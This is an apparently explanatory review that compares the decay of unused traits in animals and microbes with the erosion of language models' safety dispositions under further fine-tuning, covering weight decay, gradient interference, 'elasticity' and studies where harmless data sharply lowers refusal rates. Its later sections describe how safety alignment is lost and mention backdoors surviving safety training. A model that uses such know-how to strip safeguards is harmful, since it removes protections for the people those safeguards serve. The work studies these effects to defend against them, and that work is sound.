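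Whether an unused trait reduces fitness may be a better predictor of how long it lasts than whether it is a behavior or part of the anatomy. When insects and other arthropods become asexual, courtship and mating behavior tends to last much longer in males than in females. The few males that still appear have almost no offspring, so selection has little effect on whether they court. Females produce the next generation, and mating may waste their energy. Both sexes lose behaviors, but the ones more likely to reduce fitness disappear sooner. Behavior often outlasts anatomy in the cases biologists have chosen to study, but nobody knows by how much or in what proportion of cases.

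### Refuges, captivity and the last remaining predator

The evidence is mixed on whether animals lose their defenses in protected places, which matters to conservationists who want to release them. Impala, wildebeest and warthogs that had lived without lions for up to about 20 generations responded to recorded lion calls as strongly as animals that lived among lions. After about 800 years in captivity, Père David's deer still groom in patterns that would protect them from ticks. However, all living members of the species descend from 18 animals, which may have carried too little genetic variation for the behavior to evolve, regardless of selection.

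Rayner and colleagues cite several studies in which antipredator behavior disappeared, sometimes rapidly. They warn that removing predators from a managed population could reduce the animals' wariness of unfamiliar things (neophobia) and leave them vulnerable if predators return.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in which other predators remain in the refuge. Many animals are less watchful in a larger group, where others can also raise the alarm. Tammar wallabies freed from predators no longer adjusted their vigilance to group size and were worse at recognizing predators. But Lahti and colleagues report that even a single remaining predator species can maintain antipredator behavior in wallabies. A reserve without lions may still have other predators, which would maintain some of the pressure to stay vigilant.

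Experience also affects the results. Biologists surveying moose before the wolves returned would have found unwary animals, and might have missed the mothers' capacity to become vigilant after losing calves. To separate inherited change from missing experience, Rayner and colleagues suggest breeding each population in the laboratory for at least one generation before testing it. When biologists raised guppies from different habitats in the laboratory, they found that differences in some antipredator behaviors were largely due to experience.

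A retained response can help when the old danger returns. After people introduced trout to one lake, its sticklebacks developed stronger responses to predators, apparently building on behavior they had kept. Elsewhere, the loss of armor contributed to the extinction of a stickleback population after people introduced pike.

### Cooperative traits in microbes

Fear of snakes benefits the squirrel that has it, but cooperative traits also benefit others, so individuals that contribute less can still share the benefits. With microbes, researchers can remove the need for such a trait and follow every population from the start.

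*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium whose cells move and hunt in groups. When food runs out, they gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some become resistant spores. In a study published in 1998, Velicer, Kroos and Lenski grew 12 populations descended from a single cell in shaken, nutrient-rich broth, where none of these behaviors was useful. According to the project's web page, *MyxoEE-1*, the populations grew for 1,000 generations, and the researchers moved 1% of each population into fresh broth every day. To grow back a hundredfold, each population doubled about 6.6 times a day, so the experiment took about 150 days. Group movement, fruiting body formation and spore formation all deteriorated, though in different ways in different populations.

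*Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* reports that most of the 12 populations became much worse at forming fruiting bodies and spores. It compares them with populations from a later experiment, which also had plenty of food but grew on agar, a jelly. Bacteria on hard agar used both of their systems for moving and largely kept the ability to form fruiting bodies, while those on soft agar relied on one system and tended to lose the ability. Bacteria that ate *Escherichia coli* also kept much more of this ability than those that ate *Bacillus subtilis*.

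Food was abundant on both kinds of agar, so the bacteria did not need fruiting bodies on either. If lack of use alone had caused the decay, the losses should have been similar. The difference suggests that selection for growth and movement helped to preserve the unused trait in one environment and destroy it in the other, presumably through genes that the traits share. The survival of a cooperative trait may therefore depend more on what the organism does instead than on the fact that cooperation is no longer useful.

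#### Mutation or cost in *Bacillus*

*The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007) used simulations and regression to separate the effects of neutral decay and selection on the loss of spore formation in five laboratory populations of *Bacillus subtilis*. In four of them, the accumulation of mutations was enough to explain the loss without selection.

Mutation alone can eliminate a trait quickly if the trait depends on many genes. With 100 genes instead of the 10 in the worked example, and the same mutation rate per gene, half the population would lose the trait in about 6,900 generations instead of 69,000. Spore formation is a complex process, so mutations in many different genes can disable it. The analysis does not rule out that the trait slightly reduced fitness in the four populations, because it shows that mutation is sufficient to explain the loss,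 not that selection was absent. Karakoç and colleagues consider it unresolved how much mutation and selection each contributed in the many lineages that have lost spore formation in nature.

Recent experiments have found much faster changes, and selection clearly contributed to them. In *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication*, Barreto, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) took a wild strain of *B. subtilis* and diluted five populations daily into fresh, rich medium for 16 days. Within a week, unusually flat colonies had appeared in all five. The researchers sequenced one of the new clones and found a single mutation, in a regulatory gene called *degU*. The clone grew faster than its ancestor but was worse at swarming across a surface, building biofilms (structured bacterial communities) and secreting protein-digesting enzymes.

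To check the cause, Barreto and colleagues removed *degU* from the ancestral strain and inserted either the old or the mutated version. The mutated version reproduced the losses. Clones from the other four populations had *degU* mutations too. Chance is a poor explanation for the same gene changing in every population within days. One mutation that improved growth removed several social traits together, which explains the losses without assuming that each trait reduced fitness.

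The same mutation did not damage the bacterium's ability to take up DNA from its surroundings. This ability depends on the form of the DegU protein without an attached phosphate group, while the damaged traits depend on the form that has one. The bacteria still formed spores, but the timing changed. One might have predicted this pattern from how *degU* controls these traits, but not from which of them were useful in the laboratory.

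In the study by Sagarin and colleagues, spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling through the eleventh and last. The replicate cultures changed in similar ways, in both behavior and genes, which also points to selection. *Evolving a plant-beneficial bacterium in soil vs. nutrient-rich liquid culture* reports that fewer than 200 generations in rich liquid made *Priestia megaterium*, a soil bacterium that also forms spores, much less fit in most soils and may have disrupted its ability to form spores. Bacteria that stayed in soil changed little, but they went through fewer generations.

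#### Amoebae without a social stage

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* allows a closer comparison between removing a pressure and reversing it. Its cells usually live alone and eat bacteria. When they starve, they gather into a slug that crawls toward light and then becomes a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk. If unrelated amoebae join the same slug, a lineage can gain by supplying fewer stalk cells and more spores, which biologists call cheating.

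In *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, Larsen, Jahan and colleagues (2023) grew three populations from each of ten wild strains. Every 48 hours, before the amoebae could starve and gather, the researchers moved 0.5% of them to fresh plates of food. They did this 30 times. *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, which uses the same lines, reports a total of more than 200 to 300 cell divisions.

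| Average result | Ancestors | After 30 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance slugs traveled | 4.01 cm | 3.52 cm |
| Share of spores in an equal mixture with a reference strain | 54.3% | 51.1% |
| Spores from a fixed number of starving cells | 931,000 | 906,000 (no clear difference) |
| Cells on a plate after 48 hours | 190 million | 240 million |

Growth, which laboratory conditions still favored, improved by about a quarter. Slugs traveled 12% less far, with a plausible range of 4% to 20%. That is a modest loss for a stage of life the amoebae never entered during the experiment. Starving amoebae still formed spores about as well as before.

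The fall from 54.3% to 51.1% means that the evolved amoebae had become worse at cheating or at resisting it, so the end of social life weakened a competitive ability as well as a cooperative one. Larsen and colleagues take the fall as evidence that wild amoebae face cheating, reasoning that an adaptation tends to decay when it is no longer needed. Because their argument assumes that unused adaptations decay, the fall is not independent evidence that they do. The slug result does provide independent evidence, since crawling to a good place to release spores is almost certainly useful in nature.

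An experiment that rewarded cheating had much more drastic results. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, analyzed 24 lines that other researchers had started from one laboratory strain. In each of 31 rounds, those researchers mixed a million spores thoroughly and let them grow and form fruiting bodies. Because of the mixing, a new mutant was usually surrounded by amoebae that lacked its mutation, and it could exploit them. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines could cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and in one line 69% could not.

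In a parallel experiment that prevented the social stage, clones unable to form fruiting bodies hardly increased. Walker and colleagues conclude that something in the social stage, probably the advantage of cheating, drove the loss. Disuse weakened social traits slightly, but a reward for exploiting others destroyed cooperation in many clones. Alssum and colleagues also separated disuse from a reward for exploitation in their fine-tuning experiments.

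In nature, this extreme kind of cheating seems not to succeed. A survey of 1,039 spores from 75 wild fruiting bodies, cited by Larsen and colleagues, found no clones unable to form fruiting bodies. Wild amoebae mostly gather with close relatives, so a mutant that can't build a stalk is usually among others that can't either.

Even in the wild, though, amoebae cooperate only occasionally. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* compared the genomes of 67 strains and found that social genes vary more and evolve faster than other genes. The details fit weakened selection better than conflict between cheats and cooperators, which could also produce this pattern. The amoebae go through many generations without using these genes, during which selection does not remove harmful mutations in them. Selection can therefore protect a cooperative trait only weakly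 against decay, even if the trait is essential whenever it is used.

### Which cases biologists notice

Losses are easier to notice than useless traits that persist. A fish without eyes stands out, but a fish with ordinary eyes attracts attention only if somebody knows that it lives in the dark. The main table of cases in the review by Lahti and colleagues covers only studies in which a trait had shrunk or disappeared. Rayner and colleagues looked for behaviors that had persisted, so their examples are biased toward persistence, and combining the two collections doesn't cancel the biases.

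An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 traits become useless, and 50 disappear while 50 persist. If biologists notice 80% of the losses but only 20% of the traits that persist, they will record 40 losses and 10 persisting traits. It will look as if four out of five unused traits disappear, when the true proportion is half.

Persistence is also harder to prove, because someone has to show that the trait is useless. Biologists once proposed that the long migrations of baleen whales were left over from a time when the oceans were smaller and the whales' feeding and wintering grounds lay closer together. Later research indicates that migrating helps whales save energy, which would mean it was never a useless behavior. Extinction hides other cases, because researchers may never get to study a population that lost a defense and died out when the predator returned.

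Laboratory experiments avoid much of this bias because researchers decide how many populations to follow before they know the outcome. But researchers also choose which traits to measure, and they often choose ones they expect to deteriorate. Rich food and regular transfers also favor fast growth, which can make an unused trait a disadvantage. Experiments in broth therefore probably overestimate how fast a trait disappears when it is no longer rewarded but nothing new selects against it.

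## What changes a network's behaviour once nothing rewards it

A neural network's weights change only during training, so it has no equivalent of the mutations that keep damaging genes an organism no longer needs. If further training does not reward a cooperative disposition, whether the disposition lasts depends on how that training changes the weights. Weight decay shrinks them, noise moves them at random, and interference changes them in ways that improve performance on another task.

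### Weight decay

A training step measures the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts a few examples. It also computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, because models with very large weights tend to generalize poorly. This weight decay usually multiplies each weight by 1 − *αδ*, where *α* is the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) and *δ* is the strength of the decay.

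If nothing in the new data depends on a weight, its gradient is zero and only the shrinking affects it. After *k* steps, the share of the weight that remains is

(1 − *αδ*)^*k* ≈ e^(−*αδk*).

| | Light fine-tuning | Long training run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate *α* | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Decay *δ* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps *k* | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of an unused weight that remains | 99.9% | 5% |
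| Steps needed to halve the weight | 693,000 | 23,000 |

A company that adapts a finished assistant to its own documents is usually close to the light case, where weight decay does almost nothing. The long run is more like pretraining, during which developers usually lower the learning rate. If it fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero, about 22% of the weight would remain instead of 5%.

Weight decay resembles a constitutive cost because it shrinks a weight whether or not the weight is useful. But probably few weights serve only one disposition. If the new task also depends on a weight, that task's gradient will restore much of what the decay removes, which is a kind of buttressing.

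*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that changing the strength of weight decay had a small and noisy effect on the fine-tuning loss, which measures how well the model learned new material, not what it forgot. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examines forgetting more directly, using models that learned English and French and then trained only on English. At first, coherent context helped a model predict French as much as it helped with English. By the end, the benefit in French had shrunk almost to the level of a model that had never learned French. Models trained without weight decay forgot in a similar pattern, so something else must have caused the forgetting.

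### Random noise

Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so its direction depends partly on which examples happen to be in the batch. Over many steps, these chance differences move the weights in a random walk, the closest analogue in a network to mutation and genetic drift.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated how much harm purely random changes would do. They score a disposition by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests, and count any fall in this score as a cost. They assume that the model starts with the best possible score. For a small change Δ in the weights, the cost is then about

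½ Δᵀ*F*Δ.

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, a table with one row and one column for each weight. To compute it, we sample answers from the original model, find how fast each answer's log-probability changes with each weight, multiply these rates in pairs, and average the products over the answers. A diagonal entry is large if the answers depend heavily on the corresponding weight. The sum of the diagonal entries, written Tr(*F*), measures how sensitive the disposition is in total to changes in the weights.

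Now suppose that the change has length *η* and points in a random direction among *n* weights. Its squared components add up to *η*², so each averages *η*²/*n*, and the products of different components average zero. Only the diagonal of *F* matters on average, and the expected cost is

*η*² Tr(*F*) / 2*n*.

Suppose the safety of a model with three billion weights depends equally on 100 directions in weight space and on no others. If *λ* is the sensitivity in each of those directions, Tr(*F*) is 100*λ* and a random change of length *η* reduces safety by about *λη*²/60,000,000. A change of the same length along one of the sensitive directions reduces it by *λη*²/2, which is 30 million times as much.

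A random change to the weights does little harm to safety only because the sensitivity is concentrated in a small share of them. Tr(*F*)/*n* is the average sensitivity per weight, and if safety depended strongly on every weight, a random change would be harmful too. Springer and colleagues cite pruning experiments that support this. Modifying a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while modifying a random 3% had a negligible effect.

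Repeating the random steps makes little difference, because independent steps mostly cancel. On average, 1,000 of them do 1,000 times as much damage as one, whereas 1,000 steps in the same direction would do a million times as much. This calculation is an idealization, since real batch noise comes from differences between examples and is not spread evenly over all directions. But it still leaves a very large gap to explain, because fewer than 100 steps on ordinary instructions can sharply reduce refusals, according to studies that Springer and colleagues cite.

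### Interference from another task

Training on mathematics moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces the mathematics loss. Whether this also affects refusal depends on the overlap between the gradient of that loss, *g*, and the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, *h*. A step with learning rate *α* changes that log-probability by about −*α*(*g*·*h*). If the two gradients are at right angles, *g*·*h* is zero and the refusal stays about as likely as before. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) connects this to older results for linear models, where what a model has learned can survive new training if the new task's gradients never reach it.

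Some defenses remove the part of each update that points in a sensitive direction. This makes the update perpendicular to that direction, as one might expect it to almost be anyway when the tasks are unrelated and the model has billions of weights. Springer and colleagues argue that this protection can fail because the gradient turns as training proceeds.

#### The fourth-power law in two dimensions

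A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Let *x* improve performance on the new task and let *s* control safety. Both start at zero. The task loss is

−*x* + *cxs*,

and the safety loss is ½*λs*². The constant *c* measures how strongly progress on the task becomes tied to safety. For example, suppose that *s* is the model's tendency to open its answers with an apology. This makes no difference to the mathematics loss at first, but once the model has learned to open with a calculation, any leftover tendency to apologize raises it.

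At the start, the slope of the task loss in the *s* direction is *cx* = 0, so the first step does not affect safety at all. Training increases *x* at a rate of 1 − *cs*, which is close to 1 early on, so after a time *t* (the number of steps times the learning rate) *x* is about *t*. The slope in the *s* direction is then about *ct*, and training lowers *s* at that rate. Adding up the movement gives

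*s* ≈ −*ct*²/2,

and the safety loss is

½*λ*(*ct*²/2)² = *λc*²*t*⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 2⁴ = 16. In this example the exact solution is *s* = (1 − cosh *ct*)/*c*. The approximation is about 8% too small when *ct* = 1, and beyond that point the true loss grows faster than the fourth power.

| How the weights move | Growth of the safety loss | Twice the training | Ten times the training |
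|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | *t* | 2 times | 10 times |
| Steady movement in a sensitive direction | *t*² | 4 times | 100 times |
| A path that bends into a sensitive direction | *t*⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 times |

A loss that grows with the fourth power of the number of training steps is very small early on. If it is 0.01 after 100 steps, it is 0.16 after 200 and 2.56 after 400. A developer who tested the model after 100 steps could reasonably conclude that the new data was harmless.

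#### What the law assumes

Springer and colleagues derive the fourth-power growth for a full-sized network under three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few sensitive directions, the new task's gradient must start almost at right angles to them, and the gradient must turn toward them at a rate of at least *γ*, which corresponds to *c* in the example. They describe the loss of safety as structurally inevitable, but it is inevitable only where these conditions hold. A task with a *γ* near zero may do no damage.

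The derivation treats training as smooth descent on the loss, without the batch noise, momentum or other adjustments used in real training. It also applies only for a limited period. If the gradient initially overlaps even slightly with a sensitive direction, that overlap dominates at the very beginning, and the approximations fail later.

The proof also has a gap, because it leaves an error term that may be as large as *t*³. For small *t* this is larger than *t*⁴, so the result does not strictly follow. The two-dimensional example avoids the problem because its safety loss has no cubic term. For real networks, the fourth power is plausible but unproven.

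Another difficulty is that the theory describes a fall in log-probability, while most experiments count refusals. A model's refusals can become steadily less probable while it still refuses nearly every time, and then its refusal rate can drop within a few steps, so a sudden drop is not evidence for a fourth power in particular.

#### How well the paper's own tests support it

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. They estimated a compressed version of *F* from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. This agrees with their first condition. However, the estimate uses one gradient per answer, so it can detect at most 100 sensitive directions, which guarantees some concentration.

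They also fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which applies the cost formula to the actual change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was low for dialogue summaries, mathematics and random instructions, and high for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers. The score matched the measured harm fairly well. But training on the high-scoring datasets rewards bad conduct, so it reverses the pressure on safety instead of removing it.

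The theory is mainly meant to explain how harmless data damages safety, so the most relevant dataset is a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had picked out because training on them has this effect. Training on them raised the LLaMA model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, nearly as much as training on the bad financial advice did. But the dataset's overlap score was not clearly different from the scores of the benign datasets.

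The score also had no clear relation to harm under LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training the LLaMA model on mathematics or summaries with LoRA did not make it more harmful, although the paper describes the increase in harm as universal.

None of these tests measured *γ* or tracked the damage over time. Testing the law directly would require saving checkpoints throughout harmless training and checking whether the damage grows about sixteenfold each time the training time doubles.

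### Elasticity

The amount of data a network learned a behaviour from may also help predict whether it will lose that behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models have elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, and their theory predicts that models first lose the behaviour they learned from the smaller dataset.

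Their argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. A program can store text in less space if it gives shorter codes to words that a model predicts with high probability, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to handle a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a still smaller one (further fine-tuning). As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model compresses both original datasets less well, by an amount inversely proportional to each dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as much.

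Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further. The theorem depends on a particular statistical distribution of the data, which they name as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but a real model is trained on them one after another, and the order may matter.

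The researchers tested two predictions. One, called resistance, is that a model should move back toward its original behaviour more easily than away from it. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not by itself prove that the model was returning to an earlier state.

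The other prediction, called rebound, is that the further training has moved a model, the faster it should move back. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Training on positive and then negative film reviews gave similar results. But in both cases the second stage rewarded the opposite of the first, so the experiments leave open whether models return to their pretrained behavior when the pressure is only removed.

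#### What later work made of it

Huang and colleagues found that rebound works in both directions. They trained models on bad advice until the models misbehaved widely, then on good advice, and the misbehavior disappeared within a few training steps. A model can apparently lose recently learned bad conduct as readily as recently learned good conduct. Elasticity predicts this if pretraining favored neither.

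They also tested rebound with harmless data. They taught Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely in four ways, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to varied answers in ten styles, and then trained them on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. At the same level of safety, models with a narrower range of answers were losing safety faster.

Their theory offers a reason. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the word in the example and lowers the score of each possible next word in proportion to its current probability. If all the model's refusals open with the same word, the whole reduction falls on that word. If they are spread evenly over ten opening words, each gets a tenth of the reduction. In the simplest version of the theory, how strongly fine-tuning pushes the model away from refusing depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the openings, which is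 1 for a single opening and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for ten. This calculation does not include the amount of pretraining data.

A model also does not return completely to its earlier state. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its measured safety was back at the starting level. In one run, the average log-probability per word or word piece of the original safe answers was −1.376 in the model that had never learned them and −1.041 in the model that had learned them for 1,024 steps and then apparently lost them. Each piece was therefore still about 40% more probable, on average, in the second model. Models with more of the original training also relearned faster. Elasticity alone does not explain this remaining trace. The trace resembles the capacity an animal keeps after it stops expressing a trait, though here training has weakened the expression by changing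 the weights.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity in individual training examples. From 15,000 harmless instructions, they selected the 20% with the largest gradients and, for comparison, 20% with moderate ones. They trained a model on each set and used KL divergence to measure how far its output probabilities were from those of the pretrained model and the aligned model.

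| Qwen2.5-7B after training on | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-gradient examples | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Random examples | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Moderate-gradient examples | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |

This is better evidence than the original rebound experiments, because all the data was harmless and the most damaging examples left the model closest to its pretrained state. The evidence that large gradients point back toward the pretrained weights is weaker. In the last layer, they did so only slightly more than moderate gradients, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, and in the middle layers there was no difference. Bach and colleagues note that many large-gradient examples call for very short answers, while the aligned model had learned to write long ones. Part of the loss could therefore come from the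 change of format rather than from a general pull toward pretraining.

Other results conflict with a simple rule about dataset size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took models whose pretraining had been designed to encourage aligned behavior and, after post-training, trained them further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. Their alignment did not return to its level at the end of pretraining, even over a substantial amount of this further training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) accepts elasticity as a theoretical reason why post-training has shallow effects, but also cites experiments in which backdoors survived later safety training. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and it is also learned from a small amount of data. Later training that never includes the trigger may produce little gradient against the behavior. If so, the overlap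 between tasks would matter more than the number of examples.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

A network in training is one model, not a population. A disposition can start to weaken at the first training step after the pressure is removed, because no mutation has to arise and spread. Formulas for relaxed selection that include population size or mutation rate therefore do not apply directly. There are also no migrants to bring back a lost disposition, although developers can do something similar by restoring a saved checkpoint.

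Populations do exist at a higher level, where companies compare many models and build on the ones that do best. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process. Each model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on alignment tests and a separate true value. Models that score well leave more copies. When scores and true values were unrelated, selection raised the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm from an expected 25% to about 35%. When the two matched perfectly, no belief could both score well and do harm, so the share was zero from the start. The tests keep selecting throughout, so the simulation shows the effect of imperfect pressure, not the effect of removing it. It does show what a population model of AI would have to include, such as many models that leave different numbers of copies depending on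 their scores, and fine-tuning a single network has none of these features.

A more serious difference is that mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, while training computes which change to each weight would help. Random damage would make unused dispositions fade at a fairly steady rate whatever the model did next, and in a network this decay should be extremely slow. But directed updates can be more destructive than mutation, because thousands of steps can all push a weight that several behaviours share in the same direction. The closest biological cases are therefore those in which selection for one trait damages another. For example, a single mutation that sped up growth in *Bacillus* also removed several social traits.

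The idea of selection as a sum of forces applies well to training, because when several kinds of examples contribute to the loss, the total gradient is the sum of their separate gradients. Suppose the refusal examples push the weights one way and all the other examples push equally hard the other way. If the developer then drops the refusal examples, the remaining push moves the weights immediately, just as a trait with drawbacks declines once it stops being useful. If the refusal examples were exerting no push at that point, dropping them changes nothing. In practice, developers mostly run the training stages one after another, so the forces may never reach such a balance.

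#### The case for selective breeding

Some critics of the evolutionary analogy prefer to compare training to selective breeding, because developers choose the training text, the tasks and the scoring, while nobody chooses what natural selection favors. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and under what conditions, and over many generations they have produced dogs that mostly behave well around people. If breeders notice an unwanted change, they can select against it. Developers can likewise test a model during fine-tuning and add refusal examples if it gets worse.

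This objection arose mainly in a debate about whether training a model toward a goal produces a model that pursues it. Some writers argue that it may not, because evolution selected humans for reproduction and yet people use contraception. Critics reply that evolution selected for many particular drives, such as caring for children, rather than for reproduction as a single goal, and that people still have most of those drives in surroundings very different from the ones where they evolved. That reply suggests that dispositions can outlast the conditions that shaped them, but it doesn't cover what happens to them if further training changes the weights.

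Breeding is the better analogy in that people choose the pressure, but the changes come about differently. Breeders need a population and have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas training calculates its changes directly. Learning within one animal's lifetime is closer to training in that respect, since experience gradually adjusts a single brain. But nobody can freely redesign what a brain finds rewarding, while developers can rewrite a scoring rule whenever they like.

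People also have less control over the pressure than the comparison with breeding suggests. Their choice of what to reward can have side effects they did not intend. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics can make it less careful, just as breeding dogs for flat faces gave them breathing problems. And the people who gave a model its dispositions are often not the ones who train it next. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can continue the training for their own purposes, without including any examples of refusals.

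If dispositions were lost through something like the slow accumulation of mutations, the damage would depend mostly on the amount of further training, and one harmless task would do about as much damage as another. If interference is the main cause, the damage should depend heavily on the task. Alssum and colleagues found far more damage after training on harmless mathematics than on harmless film reviews. This fits interference better, even if the answer format accounts for part of the gap.

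## Further supervised training on harmless data

When a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant on mathematics, legal questions or ordinary instructions, the examples reward neither refusing harmful requests nor complying with them. Of all the changes a model goes through, this is the closest to relaxed selection. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues with discovering in 2023 that such training can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Qi's team saw this effect after fine-tuning a leading model on a standard collection of harmless instructions, and other researchers have since found it in several families of openly available models.

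Training on deliberately harmful answers does far more damage, but that is reversed pressure.

### How much refusal survives

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four assistant models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for one pass each. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, the model refused less often than before, and the median fall was 25 percentage points.

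| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on mathematics did little harm to any of the four models, while training on general instructions harmed them all. After training on code, the smaller Llama model lost most of its refusals and the Qwen model lost almost none. Each figure comes from a single run, so a change of two or three points may be due to chance, but a fall of 64.5 points is too large to explain that way.

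Mathematics had a mild effect in the experiments by Seth and colleagues, but it did the most damage of three harmless tasks in those by Alssum and colleagues. Alssum and colleagues made three passes through the data instead of one. They also started from a pretrained model that they had taught to refuse with 10,000 examples, whereas Seth and colleagues started from finished assistants made by large companies. Either difference could explain the contrast, which means that the type of task is not enough to predict the risk.

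Some harmless training does no measurable damage. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort 5,000 news articles by topic. The model's harmful-response rate rose from 7% to 8% on one test and fell slightly on two others. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model was trained on 100 ordinary instructions, and the average harmfulness of its answers went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5.

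Measured safety after fine-tuning depends almost as much on the test as on the training task. After medical training, the larger Llama model in the SafeTune comparison refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another. General tests can also miss a loss of safety in the area where the model will be used. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four points, to 87.5%. On questions about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The researchers also describe a collapse in refusals on those questions, but the model had refused only 8.3% of them before the training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method for this kind of problem that limits how often safety gets worse rather than the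 average loss.

### When other behavior improves

Fine-tuning can also improve behavior that it does not target. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models for four purposes and measured the effects on other behavior. Training on empathetic conversations, meant to improve emotional support, raised accuracy on school mathematics by 6.4 to 8.4 percentage points and on a general knowledge test by 2.5 to 4.4 points. The ranges cover five ways of choosing the training examples.

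The results on conduct were less encouraging than those on mathematics and general knowledge, which are abilities rather than cooperative dispositions. Training on medical questions lowered a truthfulness score by 0.04 to 0.08 under all five ways of choosing examples, while results on a test of social bias were mixed. Training on code raised a measure of stereotyping, but the three runs behind each average varied so much that some of the increases may be due to chance. The main comparison did not include refusal.

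Jung and colleagues attribute the difference between settings to what they call entanglement. They estimate which directions in weight space the other behavior is sensitive to, then measure the share of training examples that would help the new task partly by moving the weights in those directions. That share was 77% for the medical questions and 8% for the empathetic conversations. This fits the account of interference between tasks, though four settings are too few to establish a rule.

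Their results also show that more drift does not always mean more harm. When the researchers allowed more drift in the medical setting, the other behavior tended to get worse (a rank correlation of 0.48 between drift and the loss). In the emotional-support setting, more drift went with less loss (−0.74). A result like this second one for honesty or refusal would be good evidence that buttressing pleiotropy has a counterpart in networks, because the new task would be supporting a disposition it never rewards.

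### Why harmless examples weaken refusal

#### Lost routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer triggers a refusal. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection raised its harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. When the researchers first trained the same model on 10,000 additional refusal examples, the rate fell to zero, but the harmless training still raised it to 59.6%.

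To find out what had changed, they examined this second model's internal states. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and a researcher can translate the state after each layer into the words the model is likely to produce next. In the fine-tuned model, words that begin a refusal still gained strength from layer to layer, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

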